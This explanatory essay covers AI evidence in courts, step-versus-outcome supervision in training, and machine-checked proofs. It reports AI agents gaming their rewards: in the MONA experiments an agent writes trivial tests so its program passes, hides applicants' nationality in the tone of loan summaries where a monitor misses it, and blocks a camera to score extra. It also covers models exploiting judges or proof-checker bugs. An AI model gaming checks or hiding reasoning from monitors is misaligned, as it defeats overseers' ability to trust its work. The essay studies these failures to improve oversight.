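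The prompt matters because it can shape the answer. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, compares asking an AI system about a worker's productivity with asking about the worker's lack of productivity. But prompts may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and the lawyer may claim privilege over them. The draft lets the party choose whether to disclose the prompts but, as Lauwers puts it, "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence."

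This is a sensible compromise. A validation study may show that a system answers neutral questions well, but that is little evidence of how well it answers a loaded one, so the court needs to see the prompt to know whether the study applies. If the prompt is kept secret, the disadvantage falls on the party that wants to rely on the answer.

Ontario is stricter when a party hides its use of AI. Once a court finds that material is undisclosed AI-generated content, it presumes the material inadmissible. The rule mainly targets fabricated recordings, but it could also apply to an accurate AI-generated summary that a party passed off as its own work. Under the US committee's working draft on deepfakes, by contrast, someone who challenges a recording must first produce evidence of fabrication. The other side can then use the recording if it shows that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

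Courts are also asking human experts to disclose their use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports one such instruction, which follows a recommendation from the UK's Civil Justice Council.

### Is validated accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a demand for explanations can be misplaced. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and still do not fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified using them. Medicine has also adopted treatments that were backed by a persuasive theory but turned out to be useless or harmful. London would therefore accept an opaque AI system if careful tests showed that it was accurate for a particular task and population.

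Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reached a similar conclusion about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Under their view, computational reliabilism, a person may trust a result without following every step of the calculation if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from checking that the program does the intended calculation and that its results match the world, from testing whether results hold up when assumptions change, from a record of successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. Much of this evidence concerns how people built and checked the program, so judging reliability still requires a good deal of provenance, even though it doesn't require an explanation of each answer.

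London's approach has to deal with a well-known medical case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, which used readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. The prediction would have looked correct in a test on past records, but a doctor who followed it and sent asthma patients home could have killed some of them. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rules. Validation must therefore measure the effect of using the system, which drug trials do and tests on old records often do not.

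In *Machine Testimony* (2017), law professor Andrea Roth starts from the position of the person harmed by the evidence. Roth argues that a machine's output can mislead a jury in ways that resemble the faults of a human witness. Its designers may have built in doubtful assumptions, or it may have analyzed the data badly. Since nobody can cross-examine a machine, Roth proposes other safeguards, such as disclosing its earlier outputs and letting the opponent test it with different inputs before trial.

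A New York murder case shows why general test results may not establish whether a program's answer is reliable in a particular case. Two DNA programs analyzed the same material from under a boy's fingernail. TrueAllele gave no useful result, while STRmix linked the material to the defendant. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation. Even if both programs had low error rates, the court could not have used those rates to decide which program to believe about this sample.

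In another New York case, the city's laboratory had changed its DNA software after validating it, though it maintained that the change was minor. Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who later sat on the committee that drafted Rule 707, ordered the laboratory to show the software to a defense expert. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the expert found the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations. The expert discovered this by reading the code. Rerunning the original validation tests might also have revealed it, but a published validation study could not have.

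Explaining a system is different from letting an opponent test it, though London's critics sometimes treat the two as the same. Roth's proposal to let the defense try different inputs does not require anyone to understand the machine. A defense team could feed a face-recognition system 500 blurred photos of known people and count the errors without learning how it works. A developer might also explain a system clearly but let nobody else test it. London makes a good case against requiring an explanation every time. But drug companies do not get to approve their own drugs, and London's case likewise gives little support to a party that offers its own test results and does not let others test the system.

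This makes access the most valuable part of the redraft's note. Unfortunately, the note lists access only as something to consider, while the text of the rule relies heavily on finding an expert who can explain the system, even though a well-paid expert can explain almost any system.

### When a public body decides

Public bodies that use AI, for example to decide benefit claims, must often do more than show that their systems are accurate. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a Cardiff man challenged the police's use of live face recognition. English and Welsh law required the force to consider how its decisions might affect people of different races and sexes. The software's manufacturer would not disclose its training data, and the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the system was biased. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty,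 although it had no clear proof that the software was biased. It treated the duty as one of process, so using unbiased software without checking it for bias would not have been enough.

The UK government, through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, asks departments to publish what a tool is for, how it works, what data it uses, how well it performs and where people review its output. A department can meet this standard with a mediocre tool, as long as it describes the tool honestly. The EU's AI Act will require more of systems it classes as high-risk, including some that decide who gets public benefits. Their developers must use suitable data, keep technical records, and design them to log their operation and allow human oversight, as well as achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

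A person affected by a decision may also have a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a cheap phone contract because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the scoring company had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could meet the requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result. A company can often find this out by altering the inputs and running the system again.

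Running a system again with the same inputs is also useful, because generative models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two models each decide 90 percent of benefit claims correctly. One always makes the same mistakes, while the other has a 10 percent chance of error on any claim each time it runs. The second model treats identical claimants differently, which a public body would find hard to defend.

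Yet the second model's mistakes are easier to catch. If an official runs every claim twice, the two answers will differ on 18 percent of claims (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the official can review those by hand. Both answers will be wrong on only 1 percent. The first model will give the same answer every time and still be wrong on 10 percent, so a public body that tested only for consistency would choose the model whose errors cannot be found by repeating the run.

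## Does supervising the steps work better than supervising the results?

A public body that runs a model twice is checking it after it has been trained. Developers can act earlier by deciding what to reward in training, but they have long disagreed about whether to reward good results or good methods.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant, made a well-known case for supervising the steps in 2022. They describe a spectrum of ways to build an AI system. At one end, developers train the whole system on how well its final results score, and its parts take whatever form raises the score. At the other, people divide a task into small steps that each make sense alone and train the system on examples and ratings of each step. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system might clarify the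 question, search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest. A person can judge each step without knowing whether the supplement works.

Stuhlmüller and Byun first argue that results often arrive slowly or never. Nobody can wait 30 years to grade a forecast about a vaccine. Training on results works best when they come quickly, as they do when the measure is whether a viewer keeps watching a video or whether a short conversation changes someone's mind. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that AI would therefore get good at persuasion sooner than at policy or long-term planning. They also point out that people already trust some things without a record of similar successes. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

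The other argument for supervising steps is that measures of results can be gamed. Such a measure usually stands in for something that people care about but cannot measure directly. If developers train an AI business adviser on financial returns, it may learn to favor anything that raises the reported figure, including corrupting whoever does the reporting. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor before the results are known. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that this leaves no outcome measure to game, but a system can still learn to game the supervisor's rating by proposing steps that merely look good.

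One reader replied that a large hand-designed process may be harder to predict than a system trained on a single well-specified objective. Someone who knows what a system was rewarded for, and in what environment, can guess a good deal about how it will behave and fail, while thousands of lines of hand-written procedure are much harder to reason about. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the result they want. Longer processes also have more chances for error. If 50 steps are each right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them are right only about 61 percent of the time.

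This reply is persuasive when somebody can write down a good objective and observe whether the system meets it. It is less persuasive for the 30-year forecast, where there is no result to train on.

Developers might also not stick to supervising the process. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that training a whole system on one measure nearly always improves that measure, and that this approach had already beaten more structured systems in vision and language. They hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made its parts harder to understand. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why the people running the system would keep such a rule when dropping it would improve their results.

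### Two ideas with one name

"Process supervision" refers to two training methods. One scores each step of a written solution, usually in mathematics, and trains the model to earn a high total. The other rewards an AI agent's action based on whether an overseer approves of it in advance, not on its results.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes approval in advance from Ought's plan. Under approval in advance, an AI could think in private for five hours and then propose an email, and the overseer would judge only the proposal. Ought's plan seems to depend more on keeping each stretch of hidden thinking short.

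### Scoring a solution step by step

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 45 and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 3. The table shows two flawed solutions.

| | Two errors that cancel | One slip at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls baked | 6 × 12 = 62 (wrong) | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| Rolls left | 62 − 45 = 27 (wrong) | 72 − 45 = 27 |
| Bags | 27 ÷ 9 = 3 | 27 ÷ 9 = 4 (wrong) |
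| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Process reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The rewards in the table follow the formulas in Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*:

R_outcome = 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise

R_process = correct steps / total steps.

An outcome reward prefers the solution with two errors, while a process reward prefers the one with a single slip. Developers can also mix the two:

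R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome,

where λ is the weight on the steps. In this example, the lucky solution still earns more unless λ is above three quarters.

Supervising the steps requires deciding which ones are correct. Palandye and colleagues compare the model's steps with the intermediate calculations in a worked solution. This takes little effort, but a checker that compared only the numbers would wrongly accept "62 − 45 = 27", because the worked solution also has 27 rolls left. That would raise the lucky solution's score to 2/3. The usual alternative is a process reward model, a separate AI model that developers train to judge steps.

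### The early results

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison in 2022, using grade-school word problems. Training on final answers produced about as few wrong answers as training on steps, and it needed far less human labeling. But to get sound reasoning, they needed either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. They reported the two kinds of error separately:

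| | Previous best | Uesato and colleagues' best |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Flawed reasoning among the correct answers | 14.0% | 3.4% |

Out of 1,000 problems, the number with a correct answer rose from 832 to 873, while the number with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from about 716 to about 843. Checking only final answers would have shown less than a third of the improvement.

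In the next major study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions to competition problems and trained a process reward model on them. The reward model then picked the most promising of 1,860 attempts at each problem. Its choice had the correct answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer.

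This is good evidence that step scores help choose among finished solutions. It does not show that they are a good reward for training the model that writes them, because the experiment left that model unchanged. When a reward model is used only for selection, the model that writes the solutions cannot learn from the reward model's mistakes.

### Why DeepSeek returned to final answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define in problems without a neat structure. Automatic labels for the steps were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek also found that using a trained model to judge steps invites reward hacking, and that retraining the model to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the procedure.

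The company relied instead on simple rules for tasks such as math, which mainly checked whether the final answer was right. Training with these rules raised the score of an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. A rule that compares two numbers is also much harder to exploit than a model that judges whether algebra looks right.

DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' result. It did not publish a detailed comparison of training with step rewards and training with outcome rewards. R1 is therefore strong evidence that outcome rewards work at scale in mathematics, but weaker evidence that step rewards cannot work.

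### Steps that look right

Later work supports DeepSeek's worry about learned judges. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such models accept bad steps. One leading model accepted 95 percent of the correct steps in a standard test, but also 69 percent of the incorrect ones. Another accepted 79 percent of the incorrect steps.

The training data help explain this. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, 73 percent of the steps are correct, but only 14 percent of the complete solutions are. A wrong solution often contains many good steps before its first mistake. A model that learns from these labels can do fairly well by accepting almost anything that reads smoothly.

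Accepting a bad solution does more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts are right, and a judge accepts all of those along with a share α of the wrong ones. If the model makes a great many attempts and the judge picks from those it accepts, the chance of picking a right one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.36, or about 56 percent. Further attempts do not help, because accepted wrong solutions accumulate as fast as accepted right ones. A judge that rejected half of the right solutions but never accepted a wrong one would only need more attempts, and the chance would approach 100 percent. (The formula treats each solution as simply accepted or rejected, whereas real reward models give graded scores.)

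Agrawal and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the judge on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning. The judge learns to score the better step higher. They made extra pairs by treating a later step from the same solution as wrong because it came too early. In the bakery problem, the judge would learn to reject "27 ÷ 9 = 3" immediately after "6 × 12 = 72".

The share of incorrect steps that the judge accepted fell from 69 to 47 percent, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from about 4 to 13 percent. When the researchers used the improved judge to train a small model, the model's score on grade-school problems rose from 31 to 43 percent, though it did slightly worse on two harder sets of problems. The method is an improvement, but training against the judge is still risky because it accepts nearly half of all incorrect steps.

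### Keeping the final answer in charge

Another approach accepts that the judge is unreliable and limits how much harm it can do. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, have a model make several attempts at each problem and check the final answers. Each attempt then gets

total = outcome part + λ × step bonus.

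For a correct attempt, the step bonus is the judge's score for its reasoning. For a wrong attempt, the bonus is the judge's score minus the average score of all wrong attempts at the same problem.

One of the paper's examples asks for the largest possible value of a fraction with four unknowns. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. One attempt assumed that the four unknowns were equal and got 0.75. Its working was orderly and used sensible inequalities, so the judge gave it a high score of 0.736. The wrong attempts averaged 0.643, and subtracting that average left this one with a bonus of only 0.093. The bonuses for wrong attempts therefore average zero, but the model can still learn which of those attempts were better reasoned.

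This small model scored 74.9 percent on a set of 500 competition problems when trained with step scores, compared with 69.7 percent when trained on final answers alone. On another contest, the scores were 59.0 and 52.0 percent. All four figures are averages over ten runs. The version with step scores also needed only half as many attempts per problem in training. However, it had help from a judge model several times its size, so part of the gain may be knowledge transferred from the larger model.

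The step scores matter most when every attempt at a problem fails. The outcome part is then zero for all of them, so the model learns only from the judge's ranking. This lets it learn from problems that outcome rewards would waste, but these are also the hardest problems, where a plausible mistake is probably most difficult for the judge to recognize.

### A small direct comparison

Palandye and colleagues compared the two rewards by training copies of a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems and changing only the reward. They also had an AI judge assess the reasoning on 45 of the test questions.

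| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Nine parts steps, one part final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding the steps produced accuracy ten points higher than rewarding the final answer. According to the paper's abstract, it also produced better reasoning, but the paper's figures show the opposite. The model rewarded only for its steps wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. This fits the weakness in the bakery example, since a model can produce many of the expected numbers without a sound argument connecting them.

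Adding a little outcome reward seems to have helped the reasoning, but the effect did not vary steadily with the mix. A reward weighted one part to the steps and nine parts to the final answer reached only 49.3 percent accuracy, lower than either reward alone.

Palandye and colleagues state several limits. They ran each version once and used one small model. With 1,319 test questions, the ten-point gap is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of questions, but a second training run could give a different result. The comparison of reasoning is much weaker because it used only 45 questions, so 22 and 40 percent are just 10 and 18 solutions. The step reward also drew on complete worked solutions, while the outcome reward used only the final answers, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from giving the model more information.

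### Approval before the result

All of these methods still train the model to earn the highest total reward. That can be a problem when an agent's early actions affect how somebody grades its later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead.

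In one experiment, an agent wrote ten tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing those tests. Another model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. An agent could therefore do well by writing tests that almost any program would pass.

Some invented numbers show how MONA changes the incentive. Varied tests earn the agent 0.10, and its program then earns 0.60. Trivial tests look a little odd and earn only 0.08, but the program then earns a full 1.00. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each action onward:

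- varied tests: 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70
- trivial tests: 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08

It therefore favors the trivial tests. MONA judges each action only by

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

so when it trains the test-writing step, it compares 0.10 with 0.08 and favors the varied tests. The program's later reward affects only how the agent learns to write programs.

The real agents behaved much like this. When the task was to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did worse on good tests it had not written.

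Both agents received the same scores for each step. Scoring the steps did not prevent the hack, because the ordinary agent could give up a little reward on the first step for much more on the second. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who hopes step scores alone will prevent such hacks.

The explanation depends on trivial tests earning slightly less than broader ones. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out to Lindner, one of the paper's authors, that if the overseer scored tests only for correctness, trivial ones would earn just as much and MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the rating model probably scored broader tests higher even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that a human would also find ten identical tests strange. The team had not tried a version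 that rewarded correctness alone. So the overseer doesn't need to understand the hack, but it does need to rate the hack's first step lower than an honest one.

### Loans and a blocked camera

In another experiment, an agent summarized invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's finances pointed to the correct decision 70 percent of the time. The agent scored 1 point for each decision that matched the correct one and −1 for each that didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

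The ordinary agent scored higher than that, which should have been impossible. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant, and then to reject applications that sounded gloomy. A monitor for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still used the hidden code, so the monitor probably did not cause the concealment. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a code that a monitor misses, but it is weaker evidence that penalties teach agents to hide things.

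The last experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Using the original team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents given ordinary training used this trick in 91.5 percent of games. Agents trained with MONA never used it and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of games.

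The MONA agent in that game had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the overseer with simple models that had to learn what to approve. The best of these runs had no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to in only 11.9 percent of games. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most were not repeated. An agent that can hardly play the game has little opportunity to cheat at it, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

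### When approval uses the result

MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on what happens after the agent acts. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from it. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to it.

A forecast can cause the same trouble. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well a summary would score, traders might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Filan describes the dangerous case as one where the overseer can foresee that a plan will do well but not that it will do so by bad means. The overseer then knows enough to have a reason to approve the plan but not enough to reject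 it.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The agent in the coding experiment could write a program that recognized each of its tests and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* adds that an agent rewarded for approval may learn to write increasingly manipulative explanations. The essay accepts that MONA solves the narrow problem of rewarding an agent for gaining power in the real world, but warns that the agent might acquire long-term goals in other ways.

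### What MONA costs

An agent that learns only from what its overseer can appreciate will miss good ideas that the overseer can't recognize. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose developers could usually notice and correct cheating.

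*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* predicts that supervising the steps would take much more work. In its example, an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it treats its steel at. This might be the right question, but an overseer who hadn't followed the whole project could hardly tell it from many similar questions that wouldn't help. To know which one to approve, the overseer might have to repeat much of the AI's work.

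Lindner is more optimistic, because judging is often easier than inventing. He says he regularly recognizes excellent research proposals he would not have thought of himself. Both views are plausible, and the answer probably varies with how much background a judgment requires. Filan suggested a good way to measure how much performance is lost by supervising steps, by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Go suits this test because the winner is clear.

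### Where each has the better evidence

For training a model on problems with checkable answers, the better evidence favors outcome rewards as the main signal. DeepSeek used them successfully on a large scale, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' gains from step scores came from a method in which the checked answer still took priority. For choosing among finished solutions, Lightman and colleagues give good evidence for step scores, provided the judge rarely accepts bad solutions. Uesato and colleagues give a good reason to supervise steps when the reasoning itself matters, as it does for a student or an auditor, though Palandye and colleagues found that a crude step reward can make the reasoning worse.

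Approval in advance is better supported where an agent can influence its own grading, but the evidence comes from three small artificial settings. To choose it sensibly, developers would need to know how much less capable it would make their agents in realistic work.

Most of the evidence on step scores comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Even the studies that favor supervising steps mostly measured success by counting correct final answers. That makes them a poor test of Ought's original proposal, which was meant for vaccine forecasts and policy decisions whose results nobody can check in time.

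## When does an independent check make the source irrelevant?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did not have to trust Claude or Alpöge, because they had programs that can check a Lean proof.

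### What a proof checker does

A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains, goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Even 2 + 2 = 4 needs a proof at this level. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1) and so on. Addition has two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

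The proof applies them one at a time:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, rejects a proof if any step breaks a rule. Its only inputs are the statement and the proof, so the result is the same whether Claude, a professor or a schoolchild wrote the file.

Checking a proof is much faster than finding one because the kernel can check a step without the reason for choosing it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large computer.

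An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will treat the goal as closed. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows this with the claim that 2 = 2. The placeholder is meant for unfinished work and is easy to detect, since Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem. Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Is it the right theorem?

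Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis covers every complex number s and amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A person has to decide whether this is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The condition s ≠ 1 shows how a mistake could get in. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Loeffler and Stoll's version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) has an artificial value there. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which goes through the statement clause by clause, Loeffler first announced the formal statement without that condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The omission was harmless because the artificial value is about −0.977, but a value of 0 would have made the formal "Riemann hypothesis" trivially false.

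A false statement does limited damage because nobody can prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but will reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than the one announced is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it passes every check.

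In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

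OpenAI asked a committee of outside experts to examine its proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" at first to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

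For the Riemann hypothesis and its extensions, people have only about twenty lines to read beyond Mathlib, whose definitions experts have vetted. The company Axiom's machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions and related code in an AI-generated library. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and it considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes some sense because a classification is a complete list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too loose could still get through. Until somebody reads those lines, it matters who or what wrote them.

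The check also applies only to the formal proof. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem stands, but a student who reads the written version may be learning an argument that nobody has checked. The paper also proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case. This worst-case result doesn't prevent an expert from checking a short translation by reading it.

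### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was not valid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel did not check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the disproof had something in that part that a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

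In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson compares this kind of double-checking to towing a spare car that won't start either. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura is more hopeful, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs to get through. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof and given Paulson such a case.

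Extra checkers help most when they fail independently. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, only one bad proof in a million will get past both. But lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the kernel because it reused the kernel's design for that part. An AI that keeps trying until a proof passes is also more likely than chance to hit a flaw that several checkers share.

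The source can therefore matter even though the kernel's check doesn't depend on it. A person will hardly ever produce by mistake the one malformed definition that the kernel wrongly accepts, but a model trained to get proofs accepted might. A file from an unfamiliar source may also be dangerous to run, since Lean files can contain code unrelated to the proof. The communities avoided this risk by checking a copy of the proof that couldn't run code.

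They also used stronger checkers than those that accepted the Collatz disproof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote con-leche under heavy human supervision, so Claude helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. Nobody has to take Claude's word for either, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a human programmer wrote nanoda in a different language. The remaining doubts are whether set theory is consistent, which most of mathematics depends on, and whether bugs in several unrelated programs happen to coincide.

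### Weaker checks

Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The tests are 2000, 2023 and 2024, and a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all three, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. It makes three mistakes in every 400 years, so even a hundred tests on random years would miss them all 47 percent of the time (0.9925¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47). The pattern repeats every 400 years, so a tester can check this program perfectly by trying 400 consecutive years, but most programs have many more cases.

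The more wrong answers a check misses, the more the source still matters. Suppose one source is right 98 percent of the time and another 70 percent, and a check passes every right answer but misses half of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right 99 percent of the time if it came from the first source and 82 percent, or 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), if it came from the second. If the check misses one wrong answer in a hundred, the figures are 99.98 and 99.6 percent, and if it misses none, both are 100 percent. But the share of wrong answers that a check misses may depend on the source. If the weaker source is a model that learned to pass the check's tests, the check might miss 90 percent of its wrong answers, and a pass would raise confidence only from 70 to 72 percent.

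The table puts some tasks in rough order, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | Best available check | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find two factors of 8,051 | Multiply 83 by 97 | Almost nothing |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Proof checkers, and a person who reads the statement | Whether the statement is the intended one; rare bugs |
| Prove a theorem in ordinary prose | Expert readers | Errors that the readers overlooked |
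| Write a large program | A set of tests | Behavior on inputs that nobody tested |
| Summarize a thousand documents | Spot checks | Omissions, and everything outside the sample |
| Advise on a policy's effects in 30 years | None in time | Nearly everything |

A sign error has already led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code. Tasks can move up the table, though. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

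### Checking an answer is not finding it again

Suppose a company trains a model on stolen research notes, and the model produces a correct formula. A proof checker can remove any doubt about the formula, but the researchers can still object to the use of their stolen notes.

In criminal courts, the independent-source exception requires another way of obtaining the evidence. The closest equivalent would be deriving the formula again from public material, without using the model's answer. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet that standard. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again using Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed six checkers but is a rewriting of the original. Any objection to how the original was produced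 would therefore apply to the rewriting too.

Deriving a result a second time without any help from the first derivation is harder than it sounds. Knowing that a proof exists and roughly how it goes saves a lot of work, and a new model may have read the published answer during training.

An inevitable discovery argument would require showing that someone would have found the answer anyway. That is easy for the factors of 8,051, and plausible for a calculation that another laboratory had already scheduled to run on licensed data. It would be very hard for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove since 1859.

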